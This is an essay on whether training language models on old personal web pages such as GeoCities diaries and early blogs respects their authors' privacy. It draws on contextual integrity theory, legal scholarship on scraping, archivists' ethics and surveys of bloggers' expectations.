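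"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" (Brown et al., 2022) concludes that developers should train language models on text "explicitly produced for public use". Not all web pages qualify, because "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". Some contain leaked emails, or personal details posted to hurt the person they describe. Some people make a post public by mistake. Others later edit or delete what they wrote, but a model trained on the earlier version may preserve it.

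They don't think consent would solve the problem either. Ordinary users can't make an informed choice, because even specialists only partly understand what a model may reveal. A person's secrets also appear in other people's writing, so everybody who knows a secret would have to agree. The diarist could have consented for herself, but her friend's parents would have had no say.

The paper makes a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that a model violates people's expectations when it repeats their text to strangers. On that view, a developer could in principle train on the diary as long as the model never repeats it. The stronger claim is that training a public model on text meant for a narrower audience already violates those expectations, so the developer has done wrong even if the model never reveals any of the text. Most of the paper's examples are of information getting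 out, so they support the weaker claim better.

Brown and colleagues also want text that authors intended for full public use "both at present and into the future". Hardly any personal page from 1999 could meet that standard, because hardly anyone then thought about future uses. Their example of fully public text is Wikipedia. A corpus built to their rule would lean heavily towards reference works, government documents and professional publishing, which is the outcome that proponents of inclusion warn about. They admit that separating text meant for the public from the rest remains difficult, and they don't estimate how much would qualify. As a compromise, they suggest training a general model on text intended for the public, then adapting it to each user's own writing on that user's device. This would protect the diarist, but the general model would still learn little from people like her.

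*Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) extends the argument from text to images and other data. It criticizes the common practice of pretraining a model on the open web, continuing training on confidential data with differential privacy, and advertising the result as privacy-preserving. This practice gives no protection to the people whose web pages were used for pretraining.

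They illustrate this with Peter W., a real person whose phone number, fax number and addresses the language model GPT-2 could complete from a short prompt. The details came from a technical report to the government, where he had listed them for anyone with questions about it. They imagine a company assuring Peter W. that its model is private because the privacy guarantee covers a different dataset, and they doubt this would satisfy many people. GPT-2's training data also included the transcript of an online chat, several thousand messages long, whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it.

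Tramèr and colleagues consider the reply that the harm came from publishing the details, not from training on them. They compare the developer to someone who gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one convenient place, which does harm even if each detail was already public. They call this a subjective moral argument. It is convincing when a model gives out a phone number on request, but it doesn't apply to a diary that the model never repeats, because the model has spread nothing about the diarist.

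### The missing second stage

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that machine-learning researchers use Nissenbaum's terms without applying her theory. They examined nine papers on chatbots and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Seven described flows of information with all five parameters. But eight treated privacy as something simpler than appropriate flow, such as not leaking sensitive data, sharing as little as possible or obeying a statute. All nine used a stand-in for norms, usually laws or survey answers. None carried out the second stage.

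These shortcuts can be too lenient or too strict. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Many patients would rather their doctors didn't report certain diseases to the health authorities, so a survey of preferences would count against reporting. But reporting may pass the full test because it serves public health. Surveys of what authors and readers expect can suggest what a norm is, but they can't establish whether it deserves protection.

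Brown and colleagues' 2022 paper is not among the nine, and it lists all five parameters, but the last criticism still applies to it. Brown and colleagues find that training breaks some authors' expectations and conclude that developers shouldn't train on their text. They don't consider whether the benefits could justify the breach, which Nissenbaum's theory requires. Defenders of the paper can answer that it was about which models deserve to be called privacy-preserving, and for that narrower purpose the omission is reasonable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that the misuse they found doesn't make the existing work obsolete. But anyone who cites the theory to show that training on diaries is wrong still has to weigh the benefits against the breach, and the result could favour the developer.

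They do that weighing at three levels: who gains and who loses from the new flow, how it affects values such as fairness and democracy, and how it affects the purposes of the setting. For old diaries, the gains go to developers and users, and any losses fall on the writers. That makes it hard for developers to rely on benefits that they alone have estimated, though it doesn't decide the matter.

### Scraping as a privilege

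In *The Great Scrape* (2025), law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data, or collecting it automatically from websites, conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law. These principles include consent, transparency, and the rule that organisations should use data only for the purpose they collected it for.

Scrapers usually answer that the data is publicly available. Solove and Hartzog reply that "public" has at least three meanings. It can describe how many people have seen something, and for how long. It can be an official label, as with court records. Or it can just mean "not private", in which case the scraper is assuming what is in dispute. The invented diary is public only in this last sense, since only twenty people read it and no authority declared it a public record.

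They also describe how much people rely on obscurity in ordinary life. People take out the rubbish in their pyjamas because a neighbour is unlikely to be passing. If they learned that a camera was recording the street to draw conclusions about them, they would get dressed first. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in 1989, when reporters sought the FBI's compiled criminal records on individuals. Anyone could have found much of that information by visiting enough courthouses. The court held that people still had a privacy interest, because a single computerised summary is very different from papers scattered across the country.

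The comparison with a training corpus holds only in part. The FBI's files were arranged by person, so anyone who obtained one would learn a great deal about that person. A corpus gathers millions of people's pages but doesn't sort them by author, and a developer learns nothing about the diarist by owning it. The court's concern would apply if someone searched the corpus for her name, or if a finished model could answer questions about her.

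*The Great Scrape* also disputes a central claim of the permission argument, that a program reading web pages does what a human visitor does, only faster. The EFF has called scraping "machine-automated web browsing". Solove and Hartzog respond that nobody could afford to assemble billions of pages by hand, and that a difference in scale this large is a difference in kind. Their argument is persuasive for face-recognition databases, which are dangerous because they cover nearly everybody, but less clearly so for language models. A language model depends on scale, but the larger the corpus, the smaller the part any one diary plays in it.

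Privacy laws differ on how they treat publicly available information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no general exemption for it, but relaxes its extra protection for sensitive data, such as health data, when the person has "manifestly made public" the information. It is debatable whether a fifteen-year-old with twenty readers did so in 2003 by writing about her own health. If she wrote about the health of her friend's parents, they certainly had not made it public themselves. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses excludes publicly available information, as do many US state laws, though their definitions differ. Colorado's definition covers government records and whatever the individual has made available to the general public.

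Solove and Hartzog object strongly to scraping, but they reject a total ban, because search engines, archives, journalists and researchers all depend on scraping and because a ban would favour the large platforms that already hold their users' data. They also reject consent as the solution, since people click "accept" without understanding what they accept. They argue that the law should instead treat scraping personal data as a privilege, open to those who can show that it serves the public interest. They propose four principles: scraping shouldn't create an unreasonable risk of harm, it should benefit the public at least in proportion to what the scraper gains, a fair and open process should decide which uses qualify, and scraped data should keep its ordinary legal protections.

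The historian could probably meet this proposal's requirements easily. A developer could profit but would have to show benefits beyond the company, and Solove and Hartzog say that conveniences such as workplace efficiency shouldn't count. The benefits would also have to be specific and connected to the data, so it wouldn't be enough to say that chatbots are useful. The developer would have to show what personal pages add to a chatbot that other text doesn't, which is partly a question for experiment.

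### Who describes the setting

Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, accepts that contextual integrity gives attractive answers when its supporters apply it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* is about what would happen if judges had to apply it in lawsuits between companies and individuals.

Judges would first have to decide what the setting was, and each side would describe it differently. Supporters of the theory compare Google to a public library because libraries keep borrowing records confidential. But libraries also ask for identification (Diamantis had to show a driving licence to get a library card), so a company could use the same comparison to justify demanding identification from everyone who runs a search. The second stage is also vague, because judges would have to weigh values such as freedom, efficiency, democracy and security without a ranking. Diamantis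 expects this vagueness to favour whoever can pay for better lawyers and experts.

Errors would also add up in favor of allowing more use. A company wrongly stopped from using some data can change a detail and try again, but if a judge wrongly allows the use, it continues, people get used to it, and it becomes part of the norms that the next judge consults.

In a dispute over the diary, the diarist would say that the setting was a group of friends, and the company would say that it was a publishing service. The company could produce its terms of use and perhaps a notice like GeoCities' notice to members that they were sharing their thoughts "with the world". Her evidence would be her memories and possibly those of a few former classmates. Diamantis predicts that judges will turn to company documents in such cases because there is often no other written record of what anyone expected.

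One answer is that this is an objection to the theory as a legal rule, and people can still use it to think about right and wrong without asking a court to enforce it. That answer has some force, but the problem also arises outside court. A developer who applied the test privately would choose how to describe the setting and how much weight to give each value. This would be worse than a lawsuit, because nobody would argue the other side. The theory is more useful for identifying questions than for letting an interested party answer them.

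Diamantis also suggests repairs: the law could always adopt the point of view of one party, such as the person who shared the information, rank the values, or forbid some practices outright, however accustomed to them people become. The first repair would settle the invented case for the diarist, but Diamantis points out that the outcome would then depend on her perception of the setting, when it was supposed to depend on the setting itself. A flat prohibition, for instance on training with pages that children wrote, would avoid the argument over settings. Diamantis doesn't defend a rival theory and concedes that contextual integrity "may still be the best theory available".

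### Style is not a fact about someone

The theory concerns only information about people, a limit that matters more for language models than for cameras or search engines. Excerpts from *Privacy in Context* that Internet2, a US research-network organisation, has posted online define the theory by norms "specifically concerned with the flow of personal information". Solove and Hartzog also confine themselves to personal data. But a model may take from the diary only a way of putting things, such as how a teenager in 2003 complained about a teacher, and a turn of phrase isn't obviously information about anyone. Tramèr and colleagues, who criticise training on web pages, grant in passing that the syntax and grammar of private messages are not sensitive even when their content is.

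One good reply is that developers copy the whole entry, including the failed test and the friend's parents, and not just its style. They keep that text on their servers for a time, and it may also appear in a published corpus. Both are flows of personal information, whatever the model later retains. Another good reply is that style can itself identify a writer, so someone with enough samples might connect an anonymous diary to its author.

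Both replies rely on facts about the writer, and neither shows that the theory covers style itself. If a developer could strip every personal detail from the diary before training, so that only its rhythm and slang affected the model, contextual integrity would give almost no grounds for objection. The diarist might still object because she didn't want to help a company's product sound friendly. Many people would sympathise, but her complaint would be about the use of her work or her voice, not her privacy. Copyright doesn't protect style either, so she would need another argument.

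The same goes for the values a model learns. If thousands of diaries make a model slightly more sympathetic to lonely teenagers, no one has learned anything about any of the diarists. People may care a great deal about who shapes a model's outlook, but that concern is about influence and authority, while Nissenbaum designed her theory to judge how information flows.

### Which year's norms

The diarist wrote in 2003, and a developer may collect the page in 2026. The theory doesn't make clear which year's norms should count. None of its five parameters is a date, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu explain that an analysis captures the norms at one moment, although norms keep changing.

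If the norms of 2026 count, the result may depend on what developers have already done. Most internet users now know that companies train AI on web pages, and many expect it. On a simple reading, the practice has become normal and the objection no longer applies. Diamantis points out this weakness, and Nissenbaum had conceded in the 2010 book that the framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that the social structure of each setting would be strong enough to keep privacy from gradually disappearing.

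If the norms of 2003 count, one has to extend them to language models, which nobody had norms about then. That is possible, since the rule against showing the diary to the chemistry teacher plainly covered other people too. But the further the new use is from anything the classmates knew, the more guesswork is involved.

Supporters of the theory can include a time limit in the transmission principle. The diarist's terms may have been something like "for my friends, while we're at school". Solove and Hartzog find evidence for such terms in the features people ask for online, such as delete buttons and feeds that show only recent posts. In *Invisible Walls and All-Seeing Eyes*, Judith Donath, who studies online social life, notes that conversation used to vanish once spoken, whereas archives now keep casual talk and outgrown profiles and can show them again out of context. A mirror that puts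 a defunct GeoCities page back online would break such terms even before a crawler collected the page.

The most defensible reading is probably that the norms of 2003 determine what the diarist agreed to, and present conditions determine how much harm a breach would do. Authors can only rely on rules that exist when they write, and it would be odd if companies could escape those rules by breaking them often enough. This reading doesn't come from Nissenbaum's theory, but it is consistent with the theory's presumption in favor of settled norms.

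It also lets time count in the developer's favour, because some secrets expire. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, the leaked financial documents that some 300 journalists kept quiet for a year before publishing their findings. The names of their sources have to stay secret more or less for ever. The diarist would be thirty-eight now, and she may not care who knows about the chemistry test. Her friend may still care about the sentence on the divorce, and she never had the password to edit the page.

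## The archivists' case for care in proportion to exposure

Archivists, librarians and historians had to decide how to handle old personal pages years before chatbots existed. They usually have a copy already but can't reach the author. Many of them think people may use the pages, even those written for friends, but with more care when the author had few readers, has more to lose, or would get far more attention from the new use than the page first brought.

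### Three principles for GeoCities

The most detailed version of this view comes from Lin and colleagues, a group of two computer scientists, a historian, a librarian and a social scientist who studies the ethics of technology. Members of the group obtained the Internet Archive's final crawl of GeoCities in 2015 and had to decide what to build with it. Historians in a reading room can usually rely on the archivist to have dealt with the donors and closed the sensitive boxes. Nobody had done that for GeoCities, so whoever wrote the search software would decide who could find what. A North American research ethics board would almost certainly have approved a search engine for the site, but the group didn't think this settled whether they should build one.

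The archivists work from three principles. The first is context, which means asking what the author was doing and which uses the author might have expected. The second is scale, or how closely the research examines any one person. Counting links across thousands of pages therefore needs less care than quoting a home page with its author's name. The third is historical representation, the value of a record that includes ordinary people. If historians avoided the personal web to protect privacy, their accounts of the 1990s would rely on governments, companies and others with the means to keep archives.

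Links help archivists judge context without reading every page. An author whose page had links from hundreds of other GeoCities pages probably couldn't expect privacy. A page that hardly anyone could have found before modern search engines needs much more care. When the group mapped the links within one neighbourhood, the hubs included volunteers' pages, instructions and the sites of people who often signed guestbooks. Other sites had no incoming links from anywhere in GeoCities.

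Link counts are a useful but rough guide. They measure how easily strangers could find a page, which the author didn't always control, since a classmate could link to a diary without asking. The crawl also dates from 2009, when many of the linking pages had already disappeared, so a page that was popular in 1998 may look obscure. That error is fairly harmless, because it makes archivists more careful than they need to be.

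### Search, distant reading and re-identification

Lin and colleagues apply these principles to three uses of the archive and reach a different verdict on each.

They approve of most full-text search. They argue that modern search engines probably break the norms of the 1990s, because users then couldn't have expected such precise results. But GeoCities existed for sharing. It promised visitors to new members, and volunteer community leaders were supposed to look at newcomers' pages and suggest improvements. Search serves that purpose, so it does well at the second stage of Nissenbaum's test.

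They worry that a researcher could also use search to investigate one person. They suggest opening detailed search most widely for the sites with the most incoming links. Less popular sites could be searchable too, if the software could recognise and protect vulnerable authors, such as children. Researchers who agreed to anonymise their results might get fuller access. The group doesn't describe a working system. They also ask researchers to consider how time has changed the risk. An adult may no longer mind strangers reading about a childhood crush, but evidence of an old crime could do more damage now than it would have then.

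"Distant reading" is the literary scholar Franco Moretti's term for studying a large body of texts by computer instead of reading each one closely. For example, a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, picked out the names of the characters in the sitcom *Friends* from GeoCities' TelevisionCity neighbourhood. Lin and colleagues are less concerned about this kind of work because it studies structures rather than scrutinizing individuals.

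They warn, however, that distant reading usually leads researchers back to individual pages. Suppose a topic model finds a group of pages about self-harm and marks a few as typical. Historians have to cite their evidence, so the published article cites those pages, even though nobody has read the whole group or knows exactly why the model marked them. Someone who never thought of their page in those terms could take the label as an accusation. Lin and colleagues therefore want researchers to anonymise such examples as far as they can.

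Lin and colleagues are strictest about re-identification, which means linking an old page to a particular person, for instance by matching email addresses, photographs or writing style. They see little problem with people looking for their own pages, but think that looking for someone else who wrote under an alias clearly breaks the norms of the setting and needs a strong reason. A biographer of a political leader might have one, if the leader was an adult when the page went up. They compare this case to the diaries of Mackenzie King, Canada's wartime prime minister, which archivists kept although his will ambiguously asked for them to be destroyed.

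The archivists almost entirely rule out publishing a database that matches old pages to names. They compare it to the 2015 leak of user data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, after which websites let spouses search the leaked files. Automatic matches are also guesses, because people abandon email addresses and strangers later take them over. A match could attach someone to a page they never wrote.

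### Starting from the person

The researcher makes all of these decisions alone. In *Ethical Approaches to Youth Data in Historical Web Archives*, Mackinnon (2021) regards attention to context and scale as a significant advance but still thinks it important to contact the people whose pages are in the archive. Mackinnon, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, was studying how young people in Canada used the web between 1994 and 2004.

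Mackinnon's *Critical Care & the Early Web*, a conference paper from the same year, describes the method. In online interviews, people who had made web pages when they were young guided Mackinnon through the archived copies, explaining what they remembered and helping to interpret what they found. The method "begins with the person, rather than their data".

The reasons come from feminist care ethics, which starts from the relationships and responsibilities between particular people, especially where one has power over another. Mackinnon draws on Koen Leurs, who interviewed young Londoners about their online lives as well as analysing their data. Leurs argues that people are more than their data, that researchers are tempted to trust digital traces too much, and that studies often benefit researchers in ways they don't benefit the people studied. A historian reading a 14-year-old's home page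 from 1999 can see what she chose to post, but can't tell from it whether she was joking, or what she would want now that she has changed her name.

Mackinnon concedes that informed consent is almost never possible with old web archives, because users have grown up and communities have scattered. The method therefore reaches only authors whom a researcher can find and who want to talk. These authors are probably more comfortable with their old pages than those who stay silent.

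Some writers would refuse even a careful archivist. Mackinnon quotes a 2019 essay, "Delete Yr Account", by Cass Adair, a historian of trans life online. Adair grants that archives of queer and trans life are scarce and therefore valuable, but describes a trans politics opposed to archives that comes from "resistance to being siphoned up, pinned down, by state or corporate collection". For people who feel this way, losing the page may be the outcome they wanted. *Encoding Trans Archival Memory* makes the opposite case, that archiving trans lives is a way of resisting their erasure from history. Consulting "the community" can't settle whether to keep any one page, because the community disagrees and the page belongs to one person.

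In *Representing Biases, Inequalities and Silences in National Web Archives*, Hegarty (2022) similarly concludes from six weeks of fieldwork at the National Library of Australia that librarians often treat absences as gaps to fill, but that an absence may be somebody's choice.

Other archivists believe in saving everything first. Jason Scott, a co-founder of Archive Team, has described the group's virtues as "rage, paranoia and kleptomania". When the blogging service Tumblr banned adult content in 2018, Archive Team rushed to copy hundreds of thousands of blogs, many by LGBTQ+ users. New Design Congress' *Memory in Uncertainty* reports that the group offered an opt-out only after an outcry. Mackinnon's method depends on bulk copies like these.

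### Small print runs

Librarians had faced the same problem with zines, small self-published magazines that makers often hand out to friends or sell at a loss. The Zine Librarians Interest Group's *Zine Librarians Code of Ethics* (2015) recommends that libraries, whenever possible, let makers refuse if they don't want their work highly visible. It gives the example of someone who wrote about questioning their sexuality when young, in a zine for friends, and may not want library patrons to read it. An early draft, kept on the page *Zine Librarians Code of Ethics second edition*, mentions a teenage girl who wrote for close friends in 1994 and might not want her zine online twenty years later.

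The librarians also adjust their duties to makers according to exposure. They advise telling makers that a library's readers will see the work, but think this may be unnecessary when buying from a zine distributor, because makers who use one generally expect a wider public. This is close to Lin and colleagues' reasoning about links. When a maker asks a library to remove or edit something it has put online, the librarians recommend agreeing, even if the library could argue fair use.

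*On Our Backs*, a lesbian erotic magazine that began in 1984, was a harder test of these ideas. Xtra Magazine's *The radical legacy of 'On Our Backs' magazine* reports that Reveal Digital, a company that digitises independent publications with money from libraries, got permission in 2011 to digitise most of the back issues. In *Not All Information Wants to be Free*, the librarian Tara Robertson describes what happened when she found the collection online in March 2016 and asked some of the people in the photographs what they thought.

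One woman had weighed the risk to her work and decided to appear in *On Our Backs* because it had a small print run and sold in queer spaces. When she learned that it was circulating more widely, she asked the editors to keep her name out of the metadata, and they did. Another had posed in 1993 for a photographer's book, under a contract for limited use, and had never agreed to appear in the magazine. It printed the pictures nine years later with her real name on the cover. The writer Amber Dawn had chosen the magazine partly because she could negotiate with its editors and knew who its readers were.

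Robertson then searched the papers of Susie Bright, a founding editor, and found contributor agreements that granted rights for one use or for one year. Reveal Digital relied on a court ruling that it interpreted as allowing a faithful digital copy of a whole magazine without contributors' permission. Robertson argued that legal permission didn't make the digitization ethical. The company had no formal takedown policy, and it told Robertson that models who wanted their pictures removed would first have to trace the copyright holder. It had consulted "the community", meaning the libraries that paid for the project. In August 2016 it took the collection down, citing contributors' privacy, the need for wider consultation and concern about minors seeing sexual material.

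The contributors have a stronger case than most diarists because they had signed limited agreements, or none, and the scans showed their bodies and sometimes their names. Early web authors had put their own pages where anyone could open them. But the dispute shows that people can consent to publication and still have a reasonable complaint when someone greatly enlarges the audience.

It also shows that one custodian's restraint can achieve little when others hold copies. The Internet Archive offers the first issue in full, according to Autostraddle, a queer online magazine. Similarly, Lin and colleagues can restrict searches of their own copy of GeoCities but not of Archive Team's.

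### Is pretraining a kind of distant reading?

Lin and colleagues don't discuss the training of language models. They are reassured about distant reading because nobody singles out a page, and nobody does in pretraining either. The training procedure treats a diary and a tax guide alike, and the engineers read neither. Developers also have less interest in the people behind the pages. A historian who counts words in old home pages wants to learn about the people who made them, while a developer mostly wants a model that predicts text well.

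The principle of scale therefore implies that pretraining should need less care than search. Solove and Hartzog, by contrast, think enormous scale makes scraping worse. Both positions make sense, because the danger depends on whether somebody can later identify one person in the collected data.

The comparison with distant reading weakens once the model is finished. Distant reading produces a finding, such as a map of links, that other scholars can check, whereas pretraining produces a program that millions of people can question. Historians also control when distant reading becomes close reading, because they choose which pages to cite and can disguise them. With a model, this happens when a user's prompt draws out a memorised passage, with no historian there to remove the name. A developer who could show that this almost never happens with obscure pages would have a good claim to the lenient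 verdict. Otherwise, the conditions that Lin and colleagues attach to search seem more appropriate.

Publishing the training corpus should count as making it searchable, because anyone who downloads it can search the full text for a name.

Selling the product matters less than it first seems to, because historians sell books too, and Robertson points out that the researchers who wanted *On Our Backs* online stood to gain grants and tenure. But a sale can affect whether an author is willing to take part. One of the models objected both to being seen by strangers and to their reusing her pictures: "People can cut up my body and make it a collage." Reveal Digital had licensed the collection for remixing, even for profit. A diarist might similarly object to a company blending her sentences into a product, even if no reader could recognise them.

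Lin and colleagues' principles are little help with that complaint, since they mostly concern whether someone finds and examines the author. The zine librarians come closer to addressing it, because they believe makers have a right to decide how widely their work circulates and in what context.

### Care for billions of pages

One objection is that nobody could give this kind of care to a training corpus. In the late 1990s, the National Library of Australia had to ask permission for every website it archived, and by one estimate this took five to six hours of staff time per site. At five hours each, the seven million GeoCities accounts would take one person roughly 19,000 years of full-time work.

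Hegarty shows that the time staff once spent on each site gave owners a chance to set conditions. One owner let the library collect a site on condition that the catalogue used only a pseudonym. Since a change in the law in 2016, the library has been able to collect sites without asking, and staff can process one in a few minutes, so owners no longer routinely get that chance.

Even a rich institution struggles to trace a few thousand contributors. When the British Library digitised *Spare Rib*, a feminist magazine published from 1972 to 1993, it hired a manager to trace as many of the 4,558 contributors as possible. A new law then let it publish the work of people it couldn't find after a diligent search. The library still blanked out the work of about a thousand contributors, roughly 20% of the content.

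These figures rule out Mackinnon's method as a general requirement for training data, though a developer could use it with a sample of former authors and learn a good deal about the rest. Care in proportion to exposure is still possible, because it doesn't require the same effort for every page. Crawlers record links, so software could count the links to billions of pages, and a graded rule for developers could start from those counts.

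Protecting vulnerable authors automatically is harder. The blocklist used for C4 removed many harmless pages about gay life. A filter meant to shield gay teenagers from exposure could easily do the same, which would conflict with the principle of historical representation. Someone would have to decide, without these writers' agreement, whether to include them or leave them out.

Developers also chose to work at this scale. The British Library accepted gaps in *Spare Rib* in order to publish it, and a company can accept gaps in a corpus. But the people left out would mainly be obscure amateurs, which is what defenders of inclusion fear.

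### Whose purpose fits the setting

The other objection is that archivists' arguments apply to historians but not to companies. Historians preserve what people shared and help others find it, which fits the purposes of a site like GeoCities. A company training a chatbot has no such connection to the people who wrote the pages.

The contrast is less sharp than that, partly because Lin and colleagues rely on GeoCities' own marketing to establish what the site was for. In 1996 the company said it wanted to "link people and their ideas together", and an AI developer could quote the same words. GeoCities was also a business, so its members had always written on a commercial service. Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, are non-profits that train models for research, and some historians study people who would much rather not be studied.

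A better test is what each use does for the people who wrote the pages. A historian can describe the author's world to people who never saw it, while a chatbot's users usually don't learn that the author existed. Developers therefore can't easily appeal to the principle of historical representation, which was meant to keep particular people's voices in the record, because pretraining blends those voices together.

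Some authors want their old pages back. Lin and colleagues say that one of the most frequent requests they receive about GeoCities is from people who want help finding a page they made long ago and abandoned. A searchable archive can give them that page, which a language model almost never could.

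## What early authors expected of their readers

Archivists working on GeoCities had to infer from links how many readers an author had expected, but researchers who studied blogs between 2003 and 2006 could ask the authors. The answers bear on all three views. It is more plausible that authors accepted later uses by strangers if most of them assumed that anyone might be reading, while the case for restraint is stronger if most wrote for people they knew.

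### Whom bloggers wrote for

The most representative sample came from a telephone survey of Americans by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, reported in *Bloggers* (Lenhart and Fox, 2006). Interviewers called back people who had mentioned keeping a blog in earlier random surveys, and 233 adults answered questions about their blogs between July 2005 and February 2006. The margin of error is about seven percentage points. Of these bloggers, 52% said they wrote mostly for themselves, 32% mostly for an audience and 14% for both equally. Asked about their readers, 49% believed they were mostly people they knew, 35% mostly people they had never met, and 14% a mixture.

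About as many bloggers expected a good number of strangers among their readers as expected mainly acquaintances. Many were guessing, because 47% didn't know how much traffic their blog received. Only 13% reported more than 100 hits a day. Half gave meeting new people as a reason for blogging, though only 16% called it a major one. Women and bloggers under 30 were more likely than others to think they knew most of their readers.

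Pew probably missed many of the least committed writers, because it interviewed only adults and left out people who had stopped blogging. Many people must have stopped, given how many inactive blogs Perseus found in 2003.

For *Bloggers' Expectations of Privacy and Accountability* (2005), Viégas, then a doctoral student at MIT, put more detailed questions to a less representative group. She ran an online questionnaire for a week in January 2004 and analysed 486 replies. About 83% of the bloggers described their entries as personal musings, and a quarter posted highly personal material fairly often. While 46% felt they knew their audience very well, 22% felt the opposite.

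Many of the 46% explained in their written answers that they knew the few people who commented regularly but had little idea about the rest. One wrote, "I've got hundreds of readers who I don't know at all." Another said that most visitors came through Google. Bloggers who often checked their access logs, which list the computers that have visited a site, were no more likely to feel that they knew their readers than those who seldom did. Viégas explains this by pointing out that only the readers who comment are visible. Authors therefore start to think of the commenters as their whole audience, and may tell them things they would otherwise tell only close friends.

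An author could know that strangers visited and still write every entry for six friends. Authors often expected a larger audience than the people they had in mind while writing. Asking whether bloggers "knew" their pages were public doesn't capture this difference.

Some authors expected strangers to read their pages, but assumed those strangers would be like them. A blogger in Malaysia who wrote about Christian life assumed that most or all readers were Christians. A web designer in Virginia imagined an audience of other designers and a few friends, adding "but I don't have any real evidence". Someone who joined a webring for model trains in 1998 probably expected readers who also liked model trains.

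Viégas warns that these percentages don't apply to bloggers in general. The questionnaire spread through mailing lists at a New England university and through popular blogs whose authors Viégas knew, so it probably reached people with more readers than usual. Nearly two thirds of respondents were men and only about a tenth were under 20, while teenagers made up most of LiveJournal's users.

Interviews give a better idea of how people thought about strangers. Nardi, Schiano and Gumbrecht (2004), in *Blogging as Social Activity*, interviewed 23 bloggers aged 19 to 60, mostly around Stanford University, between April and June 2003. Some did not care about unknown readers because they assumed nobody would be interested. Michael, a computer scientist who posted photographs of his young son, said of very personal pages, "who the hell cares?" Others hoped strangers would find them. Jack, a poet,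 checked his visitor statistics often and liked the thought of writing for "a potentially infinitely large audience".

The researchers concluded that these blogs were more like radio shows than diaries, because the bloggers addressed an audience and wanted only limited replies. Lara blogged about her unhappiness but kept a paper diary for things she wanted nobody else to read. Other bloggers may also have left their most private thoughts out of their blogs.

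*Blogging by the Rest of Us*, an earlier report by Schiano, Nardi and colleagues on the same 23 interviews, puts more emphasis on writing for oneself and perhaps a few occasional readers. The two papers are not separate evidence, but they show that people with the same habits can look like diarists or broadcasters, depending on which remarks a researcher stresses. The sample also leans towards people who were easy to find, because the team began by searching Google's Stanford portal for the word "blog".

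### How small the audiences were

Perseus coined the word "nanoaudience" for the family, friends, fellow students and co-workers who read a typical blog. Its sample of blogs could show how often people posted and how many gave up, but not who was reading. Perseus instead asked its readers to imagine a day when 100 million people each read 50 blogs and 20 million people write them, which works out to an average of 250 readers per blog. It added that many blogs in practice had "no more than two dozen readers", but gave no source.

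Pew's traffic figures offer some support. About 22% of the bloggers it surveyed reported fewer than ten hits a day, and 17% reported between 10 and 99. Among those who knew their traffic, three quarters reported fewer than 100 hits a day. These are the bloggers' own estimates, and different software could count "hits" differently.

Herring, Scheidt and colleagues collected 457 English-language blogs for *A Longitudinal Content Analysis of Weblogs* in three rounds between March 2003 and April 2004, using the random-selection feature of the blog-tracking site blo.gs. Personal journals made up 65% of the single-author blogs in the first round, 75% in the second and 67% in the third. Most of the rest were "filters", which comment on news and other outside events, or mixtures of journal and filter.

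The latest entry on these blogs received an average of 0.4 to 0.6 comments, though about half of the blogs didn't accept comments. Between 61% and 77% of those entries contained no links, and very few linked to other blogs. This makes it doubtful that bloggers were in constant conversation. The researchers mostly left out LiveJournal and Xanga because people used those services differently. Diaries were common there, so the overall share of personal journals was probably higher than in their sample.

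The subject of a blog doesn't show who its author expected to read it. Someone can write about a divorce for three friends or for ten thousand strangers. Authors generally weren't hiding, since between 66% and 79% of them gave a first name or a full name. Friends can recognize an author from a first name, while strangers learn very little from it, so giving one fits either kind of audience.

### The readers they worried about

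The bloggers in these studies worried less about strangers than about people they knew. In Viégas's survey, 36% had been in some trouble over a post. One lost a job at a television station after colleagues found what the blogger had written about them. A woman in California was upset that an ex-boyfriend was reading her blogs, "even though I don't mind strangers knowing them". One of the Stanford interviewees cursed less after their grandmother got internet access.

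This helps developers' case to some extent. If an author feared being read by a parent, a former partner or a boss, an engineer who never looks at the page isn't the reader they feared. The argument fails if a trained model can reveal the page's contents to someone who knows the author. It also fails for authors who would object to their pages being used for training, whoever was reading.

Viégas also asked whether it bothered people that their posts would be available online for a long time, and 84% said it did not. This is the strongest figure in these studies for the permissive view. But 75% had erased or edited something after publishing it. Most were correcting typos, though 35% of all respondents had changed the content, often because an entry seemed too personal or too mean. A blogger from Nevada had removed some political posts and doubted that it would help, because Google kept copies.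 Many people who were relaxed about old posts therefore also relied on being able to change them, which they cannot do with a copy in a training corpus.

People's views also changed when something went wrong. Viégas cites two unpublished student papers on LiveJournal by Bandlow and Jensen. In the first, users were comfortable with their entries lasting a long time. In the second, people who had had a bad experience were acutely aware of the risks. If people are surveyed before any harm has happened, their answers may show only that they haven't thought about the risks yet.

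Authors' attitudes are also not evidence of how the people they wrote about felt. Two thirds of Viégas's respondents almost never asked permission before writing about someone, and only 9% never wrote about people they knew. Many used initials or nicknames, which shows some care, but the blogger alone decided what to publish.

Some readers thought that publicly available posts could be too personal to read. For *Examining Privacy in Blogging from the Reader's Perspective*, Baumer, Sueyoshi and Tomlinson (2008) interviewed 15 blog readers twice each. Six recalled times when a blogger had been too personal and hinted that they would rather not have read it. A seventh avoided such posts altogether. The researchers distinguish "private", a setting on blogging sites, from "personal", which described how readers felt about the content, so a post could be personal without being set to private. Fifteen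 people are too few to establish a general norm, and the interviews weren't mainly about privacy, but they suggest that some readers were reluctant to read posts that the software let them open.

### What happened when Usenet became searchable

People on the early internet had already learned what could happen when someone made old conversations easy to find. Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, covered subjects from programming to illness and sex. Anyone could join, and participants knew that others could save their messages, but few thought about it much. The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin, whom Viégas quotes, wrote that "newsgroup discussions felt like conversations in a room".

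In 1995 DejaNews began a searchable archive of Usenet newsgroups. Anyone could enter a username and see that person's messages from many groups, including messages written for people who shared an illness or an unpopular interest. Employers began looking up job applicants. Some users decided it wasn't safe to write about intimate matters in public, and some thriving groups collapsed.

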